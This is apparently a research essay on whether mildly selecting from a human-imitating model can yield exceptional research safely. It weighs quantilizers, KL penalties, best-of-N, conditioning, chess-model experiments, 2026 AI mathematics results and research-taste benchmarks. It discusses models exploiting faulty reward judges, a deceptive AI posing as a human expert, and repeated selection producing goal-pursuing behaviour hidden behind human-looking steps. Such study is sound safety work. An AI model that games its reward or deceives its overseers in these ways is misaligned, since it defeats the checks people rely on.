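### Staying close to the imitator doesn't select the good part of the tail

The danger in this theory comes from the search for reward. In a later paper, *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue that an advanced imitator would probably not cause human extinction on its own. One argument they reject is that an imitator would drift from human planning to optimal planning because optimal planning is simpler to describe. They reply that the two look very different in the data, and that an imitator good enough to be dangerous could tell them apart.

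This is compatible with the theorem. An imitator that gives reward-seeking behaviour a probability of one in a million will almost never produce it under ordinary sampling or mild selection, but a strong optimizer could produce it every time.

Later experiments also suggest that a KL penalty does little to stop a model from exploiting a faulty reward. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes one that trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to score well with an AI judge and varied the penalty's weight from 0 to 0.1. According to a stronger judge, every version exploited the training judge's errors to a similar extent.

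A heavier penalty can hold back good changes along with bad ones. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) compares three policies in simple grid-based games: a cautious one, one that exploits a faulty reward, and one that does what the designers want. In two of the four games, the researchers found no KL penalty weight that ranked the policy the designers want above both others, in any of ten runs or with either of two ways of choosing actions. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) explains that a KL penalty limits how much a policy changes but not the direction of the change.

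### Selection keeps the mix of what it accepts

If excellent outputs and some mistakes get the same score, selecting more strongly on that score won't separate them. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, apply this to reinforcement learning with a checker that accepts some wrong answers. The ideal result of KL-regularized training preserves the base model's ratio between equally rewarded answers, so wrong answers would make up the same share of accepted answers as they did in the base model.

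Real training can change those proportions in either direction. Li and colleagues trained a tiny network on 64 multiplication problems, using a checker that also accepted one wrong answer to each. Before training, about 13% of the accepted answers were wrong. When the checker accepted each wrong answer on only one problem, training cut the share to 2.5%, because it penalized that answer on the other problems. When the checker accepted the same wrong answer on every problem, the share averaged 16% after training, a rise within the margin of error. With larger training steps, the share rose by 60 percentage points. As in the chess experiment, training on many cases together removed isolated errors much better than shared ones.

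The amount of exceptional work in the tail affects how many samples are needed to find any, but a selector's chance of picking it depends on its share of the high-scoring outputs. Suppose that one output in 10,000 is exceptional and one in 1,000 is a mistake that scores just as high. Then 30,000 samples will contain about three exceptional outputs and 30 such mistakes, so a selector that picks at random among the top scorers will return exceptional work about one time in 11. Drawing ten times as many samples would produce about ten times as many of each, so the odds would stay the same.

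If tail erosion makes only the exceptional outputs ten times rarer, the selector returns an exceptional output 1 time in 101. If post-training instead removes nine-tenths of the mistakes and keeps all the exceptional outputs, the selector returns an exceptional one half of the time. If training makes both ten times rarer, the chance is again 1 in 11, but the operators need ten times as many samples to find any exceptional work.

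## The argument about exceptional researchers, premise by premise

The argument that a safe imitator of human researchers can't produce exceptional research has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Mild selection reaches only outputs that the base distribution makes likely enough.
2. Exceptional research is very rare among human attempts.
3. A learned human prior makes it rarer still.
4. Therefore, any selection strong enough to reach exceptional research is too strong to count as mild.

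Whether the conclusion follows depends on how rare exceptional research is and how much rarer a model makes it. There is no agreed measure of either, so the figures in the examples below are assumptions.

### The argument in numbers

Suppose that one in 10,000 human attempts at some research problem is exceptional, one in a million is seriously harmful, and the score doesn't penalize the harmful ones. A model that learned these frequencies exactly would need about 30,000 samples for a 95% chance of at least one exceptional attempt. A model that produces exceptional attempts a tenth as often would need about 300,000.

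Even with a score that ranks exceptional work near the top, a quantilizer would have to keep only the top 1 in 10,000 outputs to return exceptional work almost every time. By the 1/q bound, it could then make harmful attempts up to 10,000 times as likely.

| Model | Samples for a 95% chance | Fraction the quantilizer keeps | Limit on the chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact frequencies | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
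| Exceptional attempts ten times too rare | 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10% |
| Exceptional and harmful attempts both ten times too rare | 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1% |

Tail erosion makes selection more dangerous only if it removes exceptional work faster than harmful behavior. That could easily happen, since Cohen and colleagues argue that even an ideal imitator assigns some probability to acts its demonstrators would never take.

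A milder quantilizer lowers both the risk and the benefit. With the exact frequencies, one that keeps the top 1 in 1,000 returns exceptional work at most 10% of the time, and its chance of harm is at most 0.1%. Thirty runs have about a 96% chance of producing at least one exceptional attempt, but the limit on the chance of harm rises to 3%. Best-of-N with 30,000 samples has almost the same risk, because there is about a 3% chance that the samples include a harmful attempt.

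The conclusion also depends on how common harm is among human attempts. If only one attempt in a billion were harmful, a quantilizer that kept the top 1 in 100,000 would have at most a 0.01% chance of choosing a harmful one. Many people would accept that risk for an important result, whether or not they would call the selection mild.

### Selecting at every step

The first premise treats a research project as a single draw from the base distribution. But a project has many steps, and operators could select at each one.

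Suppose an exceptional project needs ten steps to go well, and a typical researcher gets each step right 40% of the time. All ten go well about once in 10,000 projects (0.4^10). Operators who draw ten attempts at every step, and can recognize a good one, will get all ten steps right 94% of the time. They need 100 samples in total, compared with 30,000 if they draw whole projects for the same chance of success.

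A quantilizer that keeps the top 40% of attempts at each step would also succeed. Each selection is very mild, since it makes no attempt more than 2.5 times as likely. But these factors multiply, so over ten steps a particular sequence of choices can become 2.5^10, or about 9,500, times as likely. A single selection of the top 1 in 10,000 attempts allows nearly the same increase.

Some AI safety researchers regard the result of a single mild selection as a slightly lucky imitation of a person. They warn that repeated selection towards a distant goal can soon produce a system that pursues the goal for its own purposes, using steps that each look human.

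This matters much more when harm requires a whole sequence of steps than when one bad step is enough. If one bad step is enough, and the chance of it is one in ten million at each of ten steps, mild selection at every step can raise the total risk to at most 2.5 in a million. If harm requires a plan that runs through all ten steps, and people carry out such a plan once in a million projects, the upper limit is almost 1%. Real projects fall in between, because early choices affect which later steps a person would consider.

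The operators could also score each short stretch of work by how good a person thinks the resulting situation is, and give the system no distant goal. In chess, such a system would repeatedly find a few moves that lead to a position its user likes but could have reached only by luck. It would play much better than the user, though worse than an engine that could choose any move. Its safety would depend on the user's judgement, since a bad position that looks good to the user would still score well.

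### Researchers, papers and ideas

Chess ratings provide a figure for the second premise. On the Elo scale, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91%, counting a draw as half a win. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) reports that a rating of 2500 is typically considered the threshold for grandmaster-level play and corresponds to the 99.6th percentile on Lichess, or about one player in 250.

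A similar figure for researchers wouldn't settle how rare exceptional research is, because the answer depends on whether we count researchers or papers. Suppose that one researcher in 250 is exceptional, that one in 40 of their papers is exceptional, and that nobody else writes exceptional papers. If everyone publishes equally often, one paper in 10,000 is exceptional. A random sample would then need about 750 papers to have a 95% chance of including one by an exceptional researcher, but about 30,000 to have the same chance of including an exceptional paper.

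The idea behind an exceptional paper may be more common than the paper, because several people may have had it and dropped it or lacked the skill to develop it. If so, a model that finds the idea could do the rest with ordinary competent work. But if nobody has ever had an idea, its frequency among human attempts is unknown and may be far below one in 10,000.

Exceptional people also do much of what everyone else in their field does. In *CHSM8*, Badanin (2026) trained a chess model on games between strong players and tested it on games by 99 of the world's top players. Without the player's name as input, the model's first choice matched the player's move 54.7% of the time, compared with 5.8% for a random legal move. Adding the name raised the match rate only to 56.2%. Badanin explains that strong players mostly play the moves any strong model predicts.

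If research is similar, an exceptional project may differ from a competent one at only a few points. Selection would then need to be strong only at those points, but operators might not know in advance which they are.

### Asking for skill instead of selecting for it

An output that is rare overall may be much more common in the right context. In the example above, one paper in 10,000 is exceptional, but among papers by exceptional researchers the share is one in 40. If a prompt could make a model write as one of those researchers, about 120 samples would give a 95% chance of at least one exceptional paper.

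Conditioning, which means sampling from a model given some context, weakens the third premise. A model may make exceptional researchers ten times too rare in its ordinary output and still imitate them well when prompted to. The premise holds only if the model also underestimates the probability of their best work within that context.

Jermyn (2022), in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, considers prompting a language model to write as a good person explaining how they intend to accomplish a task. A single sample would then be about as capable as a random good person, who is very unlikely to take over the world or to solve problems in quantum chemistry. Adding to the prompt that the person is "extremely capable" should produce work at the top of the human range.

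Jermyn thinks this would also make bad outcomes more likely. The model might write as a biologist who invents a very beneficial technology that also makes pandemics easier to engineer. This danger comes with any increase in human ability and isn't specific to AI. The model might also write as someone who wrongly believes they are good, which would fit the prompt equally well.

Drawing many samples and keeping the best adds dangers. The best sample might come from an imagined biologist more capable than anyone alive, or from a real one having the best insight of their life, but it might also come from a deceptive AI pretending to be a biologist. Stronger selection can favor samples that are further from anything the operators have reason to trust.

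Conditioning on a context that has probability c under the model can make an output at most 1/c times as likely. In the example, asking for an exceptional researcher can multiply the chance of harm by up to 250, and keeping the top 1 in 40 papers can multiply it by up to another 40. Together they can multiply it by up to 10,000, the same limit as for selection alone.

But that worst case occurs only if exceptional researchers write all the harmful papers. If they write harmful papers no more often than anyone else, at a rate of one in a million, the limit is 40 in a million, or 0.004%. Conditioning also doesn't use a score, so it doesn't favour outputs that a faulty score would rate too highly.

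However, a prompt may not pick out the intended context, because much of the text that introduces someone as extremely capable is fiction or advertising. A reader of Jermyn's post pointed out that internet text indicates quality only indirectly, for example by describing research as Nobel prize-winning. If the training data came with explicit scores, operators could ask for work in the top 5%.

Jermyn concludes that quantilizers don't make generative models much more useful for safety. They become more dangerous as they become more powerful, and they need many samples for little selection. Selecting the top 1 in 10,000 requires about 10,000 samples but provides only about 13 bits of selection, equivalent to choosing the better half 13 times. Jermyn expects larger models trained for longer to be more competitive.

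One reader replied that quantilizers were meant to be safer than systems that don't imitate people at all, so they don't have to be safer than the model they sample from. That reader worried more that the training data might already be unsafe. Another reader noted that the guarantee disappears if an output can do unlimited harm that the score doesn't measure, and Jermyn doubted that useful limits on such harm exist.

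A third suggestion was to ask only for fairly good biology but keep training the model on its own output, so that the standard for fairly good rises over time. In a simplified version, each round keeps the better half of the outputs and the next model learns them exactly. After 13 rounds, the model would write only what was originally the top 1 in 8,192. This needs far fewer samples per output than one strong selection, but the worst-case factor is still 8,192. Jermyn thought a gradual path might avoid a sudden switch to imitating a deceptive AI, but wasn't reassured, because a model could also become dangerous gradually. Retraining on selected output can also remove variety, as it did in the experiments on filtered synthetic data.

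### Chess models with adjustable skill

Chess games on Lichess come with the players' ratings, so researchers can test how much a model gains from being asked for skill.

In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained a small model to predict the next character in records of chess games that didn't include ratings. The model learned to estimate the players' skill anyway. A simple classifier could use the model's internal activity to distinguish players rated below 1550 from those above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% when applied to a network with random weights.

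Karvonen then averaged the model's internal activity over 2,000 games by strong players and subtracted the average over 2,000 games by weak ones. Adding the difference to the model's activity during a game made it play as if the players were stronger. Against Stockfish's weakest level, its score rose from 16.7% to 43.2% in games that began with 20 random moves, but only from 69.6% to 72.3% in ordinary games.

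The probable reason is that random moves look like beginners' play, so the model predicted more bad moves. The classifier labelled 99.4% of those games as low-skill. In ordinary games, the model had little to gain because the players it learned from had an average rating of 1690, which Karvonen considers above the model's own ability. So improving a poor context can recover skill that the context had hidden, but the gain is small when the model is already near its limit.

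The chess model Maia-2 takes the players' ratings as an input, in 11 categories from below 1100 to 2000 and above. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) tested whether the model has less chess knowledge at its lower settings. They collected over a million positions where it blundered at its lowest setting and played the best move at higher ones. They counted a move as a blunder if it lowered the probability of winning by more than ten percentage points.

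Simple classifiers could identify 172 chess concepts, such as threats to particular pieces, from the model's internal activity with about 96% accuracy at every setting. That activity therefore still contained information about the threats when the model played like a beginner. Jiao and colleagues then retrained only the last layer, which turns the activity into a choice of move. This raised the share of best moves in the lowest rating band from 14.4% to 82.8% in positions not used for the retraining.

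The result is encouraging for conditioning, but the experiment didn't test whether the model has any skill beyond its highest setting. Jiao and colleagues chose positions that the model could already solve at a higher setting and trained the last layer to produce those same moves. This recovered skill that the model normally shows only when imitating stronger players.

A newer model, Maia-3, accepts a continuous range of ratings. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, raised its rating input from 700 to 2500 in positions where one move could attack the enemy king and queen together. Among the moves that left a piece open to capture, the probability of the most likely one more than halved in pawn, knight and rook positions and fell by a third in bishop positions, but the move didn't disappear.

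Asking a model for skill works only if its training data connected the request with skill. Badanin's chess model follows many descriptions written in ordinary language. It castled on the queen's side and attacked with its pawns much more often when asked to. But asking it to play like an 800-rated player, or badly on purpose, had no measurable effect on its strength. All the players in its described games had ratings of at least 2200, so the training data never paired such a description with weak play. Requests for strong play made no difference either.

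Only prompts that named particular bad habits weakened the model's play. When told to move instantly and ignore every threat, it played at a rating of 1605, compared with 1794 without a prompt. A language model might similarly respond better to a description of what exceptional researchers do than to a request for exceptional research.

### How far conditioning gets at the top

Strong players are rare in the data, but developers can compensate. According to *Chessformer* (2026), which introduced Maia-3, most online games come from the middle of the skill range, so the developers resampled them to represent all levels equally in training. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues similarly trained their model, Allie, on roughly equal numbers of games from each 100-point rating band.

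If a model generates a group at a tenth of its true frequency, raising the group's share of the training data tenfold might correct this. But it adds no new examples, so the model may still learn little about what makes the group exceptional.

Allie then played thousands of games against people on Lichess. The table shows each version's performance rating against players at two levels. Ideally, the two ratings would be 1100 and 2500, except for the version that always aims for 2500.

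| Version of Allie | Against 1100-rated players | Against 2500-rated players |
|---|---|---|
| Samples a move, set to the opponent's rating | 1134 | 2136 |
| Plays its most likely move, set to 2500 | 1799 | 2260 |
| Searches 50 continuations for every move | 1180 | 2318 |
| Searches 50 on average, more where people would think longer | 1196 | 2528 |

Conditioning was enough for Allie to imitate weak players, but it left the model more than 350 rating points short of the strongest ones. The version that sampled its moves scored 11.1% against players rated above 2400. A modest amount of search closed the gap, particularly when Allie searched more in positions where it predicted a person would think longer. The search used Allie's estimates of who was winning, which it had learned entirely from human games.

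These results support a weaker form of the third premise. Even with an explicit skill setting and a balanced training set, the learned model underperformed the exceptional people it was imitating. One likely reason is that a strong player calculates several moves ahead, while the model without search has to choose immediately. If so, the model underperforms because it leaves out that calculation, and a model that reasons at length before answering might come closer to the player's skill.

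The results also count against the conclusion, because an average of 50 continuations per move is far fewer than 10,000. But search doesn't draw its continuations at random, so the limit for best-of-N doesn't apply to it. The gains from searching at every move add up over a game, as they do over the steps of a research project.

More recent models show a similar gap. Badanin tested several models that imitate human play against Stockfish, setting those that accept a target rating to 2800. Maia-3 performed at 2271 and a newer version of Allie at 2232. Ratings against Stockfish aren't directly comparable with Lichess ratings, so the shortfall may not be exactly 500 points, but the models clearly didn't reach the requested level.

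### When imitation is too poor or too good

Two thought experiments test what happens when a model imitates people very badly or almost perfectly.

A person and a program can both solve Sudoku puzzles, but the program can't use the person's method. When it is trained to imitate the person, it fills in grids that look plausible but are usually wrong. If a puzzle has 50 empty squares and the program gets each one right 80% of the time, it will complete the whole grid correctly about once in 70,000 attempts (0.8^50), even if the person almost never fails.

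A quantilizer would need an extremely small q to find the solution. The third premise holds here in an extreme form, and the second isn't necessary, because something ordinary for a person has become exceptional for the imitator. Exceptional research might likewise be rarer for the imitator than for people if it depends on long chains of reasoning that the model can only partly follow.

The operators could replace the quantilizer with a KL penalty, which allows particular outputs to become much more probable. The program could then solve the puzzle by its own method. But the operators would lose much of their assurance that it was working as a person would, and that assurance was the reason for imitating a person.

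In the second thought experiment, the imitator predicts a particular person almost perfectly. Selection achieves little here because the imitator's actions barely vary. If the imitator gives one action a probability of 99.9%, a quantilizer that keeps the top 1% will still choose that action at least 90% of the time.

One reply is that the variation can come from the starting conditions. People often choose one plan over another because of what they happened to think of first. The operators could ask what the person would do after seeing the options in a different order, in a slightly warmer room, or with some random words in mind. Some changes would make the decision worse, such as a different room temperature when the person is deciding whether to wear a jacket. But for research, the method would produce something like the work the same scientist would do on many different mornings.

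A near-perfect imitator of an exceptional researcher might need no selection, because its ordinary output would be exceptional as often as the researcher's. The argument is therefore strongest against imitators that can occasionally produce exceptional work but cannot reproduce the people who do so regularly.

### Recognizing exceptional work

In most of the examples so far, the judge selecting the output can recognize exceptional work. If the judge also approves some ordinary work, conditioning improves the odds of picking exceptional work, but drawing more samples doesn't, as with the high-scoring mistakes described earlier.

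Suppose that the judge approves all exceptional papers but also 1% of ordinary ones. If one paper in 10,000 is exceptional, only about 1% of the approved papers are exceptional. If one in 40 is exceptional, the share rises to about 72%, so the judge may be quite useful at that rate despite being hopeless at the lower one.

With a good enough judge, selection can produce results far better than those of the people in the training data. One system in Badanin's comparison, Matilda, uses Stockfish to choose among moves suggested by Maia-3. It performed at a rating of about 3009, more than 700 points above Maia-3 alone. The excellent moves were evidently already among the human-like suggestions, but Maia-3 didn't rank them first. However, Stockfish is a powerful optimizer that plays far better than any person, so this isn't mild selection.

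Research has no equivalent of Stockfish. A program can check whether a proof is correct, but not whether the theorem was worth proving, and experts may disagree for years about the value of a new idea.

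## What AI systems that do research show so far

In 2026, AI systems solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of the company's internal Claude models. The hypothesis concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spaced, and *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) calls it arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. Six weeks earlier, OpenAI had published results on 372 open problems in a single day.

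So tail erosion hasn't kept learned models from producing exceptional research. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* calls even the successes up to July 2026 an "existence proof" that AI can contribute significantly to research mathematics. But the argument about safe imitators concerns producing such work by mild selection from a human prior, and these systems seem to have produced it in a different way.

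### New constructions and familiar tricks

At least one of OpenAI's October proofs, that of the Unique Games Conjecture, does more than recombine published mathematics. The conjecture implies that, for many optimization problems, doing even slightly better than a standard approximation method is intractable. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist, had worked towards a proof for many years. In messages quoted in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), Moshkovitz says that OpenAI's proof introduces a completely new code, built by a strange recursive construction, and calls it "alien craziness". Moshkovitz still suspects that a more natural proof exists.

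Another result contradicted what most experts expected. In 2007, Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg asked whether a quantum computer could carry out any operation efficiently if given a suitable source of non-quantum answers. OpenAI's model proved that it could. A system that gave the field's majority view, as the low-temperature chess models gave the majority move, would probably have got this wrong.

Other proofs rely more on known methods. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) discuss OpenAI's proof of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, published before Alpöge's result. The proof contains a new sieve, a tool for studying primes, but by the paper's own account its contribution is to make two existing methods compatible. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognized a favourite trick from his own work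 in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems. He still called both solutions "deeply creative".

Of the 372 results, only 78 are counterexamples, and most of the rest prove or disprove general statements. Few of the results came from finding a single odd example by luck.

The proofs also don't read like human work. Moshkovitz could not follow the Unique Games paper without AI help, and the day after the release Aaronson thought people had understood almost none of the proofs. A model that only imitated mathematicians would rarely write such papers, which suggests that the system had moved some way from its human prior.

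### Counting the attempts

A success rate would help show how much selection went into these results, but developers have disclosed little. Around the start of August, OpenAI published solutions to ten problems by an internal version of its Astra model. According to a statement that thezvi quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the tokens needed to find the solutions would have cost about $2,000 in total. That figure excludes the failures, and Willison (2026) pointed out at the time that OpenAI hadn't said how many there were. Persiflage (2026), in *OpenAI, updated*, passed on a rumour that the team had tried about 500 problems.

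OpenAI released more information in October. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and obtained the 372 results. Of these, 63% are full solutions and another 27% solve special cases. The table compares this with the August rumour and two sets of test problems. A commenter on Understanding AI gives the count for Epoch AI's collection of open problems. *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports the best model's result on the second batch of First Proof, a test of research-level mathematics.

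| Problems | Tried | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August 2026 | about 500 (rumour) | 10 | 2% |
| OpenAI, October 2026, all results | about 4,000 | 372 | 9% |
| OpenAI, October 2026, full solutions only | about 4,000 | about 234 | 6% |
| FrontierMath: Open Problems | 50 | 3 | 6% |
| First Proof, second batch, June 2026 | 10 | 6 or 7 | 60–70% |

These are rates per problem, which can be much higher than rates per attempt. If OpenAI's model tried each of the 4,000 problems once, it succeeded on 9% of its attempts. If all the problems were equally hard, the rate per attempt would be about 1% with ten tries at each problem and about 0.1% with a hundred. The problems surely weren't equally hard, so the model may solve some nearly every time and most never.

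*OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. That rules out large teams of agents for those results, but not repeated runs of the same prompt.

A single attempt can also contain a great deal of search. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service, roughly three hours of thinking. Leech and colleagues convert this very roughly into 1 to 20 million tokens. At 130,000 tokens per novel, that is about eight to 150 novels' worth of working for each result. A model can use those tokens to try an approach, find the flaw and start again many times, and counting attempts doesn't capture this selection.

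OpenAI didn't explain in its announcement how its staff or the model decided which outputs were successful proofs. Leech and colleagues found that 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Only ten results came with their prompts and a summary of the model's reasoning.

### Why these results don't test mild selection

OpenAI trained these models to do more than imitate people. Its researcher Mark Chen, cited by Latent Space, attributes Astra to years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and post-training. According to The Decoder, OpenAI also used reinforcement learning to help produce its 2025 model for the mathematics olympiad. OpenAI did not explain in its October announcement how it trained the internal model behind the 372 results, but reinforcement learning very likely played a part.

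Such training can change probabilities far more than mild selection can. If a base model would prove some theorem once in a billion attempts and the trained model proves it once in ten, training has made a proof 100 million times as likely. The ideal result of training with a KL penalty allows an increase this large at β = 0.05, since e^20 is about 485 million. A quantilizer would have to keep only the top 1 in 100 million outputs to match that increase, and its limit on expected harm would rise to 100 million times the base distribution's expected harm.

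If the base model would have proved the theorem once in a hundred attempts, training made a proof only ten times as likely. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 could have done as well if it could reliably recognize a correct proof.

The October announcement doesn't give a success rate for the base model, so outsiders can't tell which case is closer to the truth. Earlier experiments gave conflicting results on how often reinforcement learning adds solutions that the base model couldn't practically reach. Someone with access to the base model could test this directly by sampling many attempts at the same problems and checking them in Lean.

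Even that test would be hard to interpret. Mathematicians publish finished proofs but seldom their failed attempts, so a base model asked for a proof may attempt a finished one without first working through the problem. It could fail for that reason, as Allie did without search, even if it had retained all the rare ideas in its training data.

Mildness also matters less in formal mathematics than elsewhere because the score is less likely to be faulty. If the operators have stated a theorem correctly in Lean, the checker measures correctness almost perfectly, so searching harder is unlikely to turn up an invalid proof that passes. The remaining danger is that the trained system may behave differently from people in ways unrelated to its proofs.

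### How varied a model's research ideas are

Most research problems have no such checker, so operators would have to choose among ideas before anyone knew which would work. The number of different ideas the model generates limits their choice.

In 2024, Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto at Stanford University compared machine-learning research proposals on seven topics from human experts and from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model at the time. The model's proposals were competitive, according to the summary *When LLMs Propose Research Ideas*. But when the researchers had the model generate thousands of ideas, few were distinct.

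Repetition makes best-of-N sampling less effective. If a model generates 4,000 ideas and only 200 are distinct, it is choosing the best of 200, and further samples will mostly be copies. But the number of distinct ideas doesn't measure how good the missing ones would have been, and the ideas the model repeats might be the best ones.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now an old model, and changing the prompt can add variety. To get more diverse proposals for *TASTE*, a test described below, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) varied the paper summaries they gave Claude Opus 4.6.

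*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a newer comparison of models with human experts, looks at ideas they actually tried on eight problems in AI research, such as choosing training data for a language model. Models and experts worked under the same conditions. They designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent, the same in every run, wrote and ran the code.

Jaffe and Sherburn then sorted 540 of the models' final submissions, 30 from each of 18 models, by how new they were:

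- Tuned: an existing recipe with adjusted settings.
- Composed: a new combination of known components.
- Modified: at least one known component with a changed structure.
- Invented: at least one component that doesn't exist in the literature.

None of the 540 experiments was classified as Invented, nor were any of about 1,600 further experiments, including failed and rejected ones, from the most efficient tenth of the runs. An AI model with web access classified them, so it may have missed some inventions or overlooked earlier versions of others.

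The human experts didn't invent anything either. Of their submissions, 20% were Tuned, 72% Composed and 8% Modified. By this measure, they were no more inventive than the models, but the human sample is far too small to measure the tail. By the 3/p rule, finding no inventions among the models' 540 submissions suggests that their rate is below about 0.6%. There were only 24 experts, with roughly one submission each, so the experts' rate could be as high as 12%.

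Modified submissions were rare before GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from 2026, making up at most one in 30 of any earlier model's submissions. Runs that used computing time more efficiently tended to have more Composed and Modified submissions and fewer Tuned ones. But the strongest submissions still didn't depend on novel ideas.

This seems at odds with the new code in the Unique Games proof. The difference may be because the TasteVal tasks reward any improvement in a score, so a good combination of known methods can score well. Researchers have usually already tried such combinations on a famous conjecture without success.

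### Choosing experiments with feedback

TasteVal's main measure is how efficiently a researcher uses experiments. Each attempt had at most 40 hours of computing on one H100, an AI chip. If the best human attempt took 40 hours to reach some score and a model reached it in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Since December 2025, the multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months.

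The human standard was the best attempt at each task. There were 24 experts for eight tasks, so each best attempt came from a group of about three people, who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. Opus 5.5 therefore outperformed strong researchers, but a group of three will seldom include someone as exceptional as the people the argument is about.

The models have an even larger advantage on cost. An attempt cost an average of $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with a human expert, including salary. For the price of one human attempt, operators could run the model 32 times and keep the best result.

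To choose well among those results, they would need to tell real improvements from luck. The strongest human experts first measured how much the score varied across repeats of the same experiment, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. The more noisy results one compares, the more the highest score is likely to be inflated by luck, so measuring this variation matters most when selection is strong.

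The models also did worse without a clear score. Jaffe and Sherburn made versions of four tasks that hid both the scoring method and the scores from the model. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The human experts could see their scores, so the lower figures probably understate how the models would compare with them under equal conditions.

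TasteVal doesn't cover the choice of which problem to work on, which Jaffe and Sherburn consider a significant part of research taste.

### Judging proposals without feedback

Baig and colleagues tested something closer to that choice, using research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Experienced AI safety researchers scored the proposals individually, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The test includes only the 92 pairs of proposals where the researchers were confident and the scores differed by at least two points out of five. A model has to identify which proposal in each pair the researchers preferred.

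Claude Fable 5 did best, agreeing with the researchers on 60% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for another human researcher. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best models at general agentic tasks, scored close to chance.

Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. If those pairs are part of the 92, it agreed with the researchers on only about four of the remaining 18, where both proposals answered the same question. Random guessing would do that badly less than 2% of the time. Eighteen pairs is a very small sample, but best-of-N requires this kind of comparison because it ranks many answers to one request. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that, when comparing proposals for the same question, models give too much weight to how well each one answers it.

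The correct answers in this test are opinions, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which was better. Before discussion, the researchers' estimated agreement was only 53%. A model could disagree with them and be right, and most of them might mark down an exceptional proposal. Other tests of judgement also have weaknesses. In *TastyBench*, near-frontier models were poor at predicting which papers would gain citations fastest, but its researchers suspect that citations are a flawed measure of good research.

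### What a weak judge does to selection

Opus 5.5 could be a good experimenter and still be a poor judge of proposals. If it picks a bad experiment, it loses a few hours of computing but learns something from the results, whereas it has to judge a proposal from the text alone.

A judge's accuracy strongly affects whether an exceptional proposal survives a knockout tournament. If a judge compares 1,024 proposals in pairs until one is left, a single exceptional proposal has to win ten comparisons in a row. If the judge prefers it 77% of the time, the researchers' estimated rate of agreement in TASTE, it wins the tournament 7.3% of the time (0.77^10). At 60%, Fable 5's rate, it wins 0.6% of the time. At 50%, it wins about 0.1% of the time, as often as any other proposal.

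These figures are only illustrative. An exceptional proposal might be easier to recognize than those in the test, or harder if it looks strange. Repeating each comparison would help if the judge's mistakes were independent. The majority of nine judgements, each right 60% of the time, would then be right 73% of the time. But one model asked nine times will tend to make the same mistake.

The weak judge would gain more from a base distribution with more exceptional work than from human-level judgement. If one proposal in 16 were exceptional, it would have to win only four comparisons, and a judge who is right 60% of the time would choose it 13% of the time. A judge who is right 77% of the time would choose the exceptional proposal only 7.3% of the time if it were one in 1,024. Tail erosion therefore does the most damage in fields such as AI safety, where nobody can easily check which proposal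 is best. In mathematics, a reliable checker can find one correct proof among thousands of failures, provided that the model produces one.
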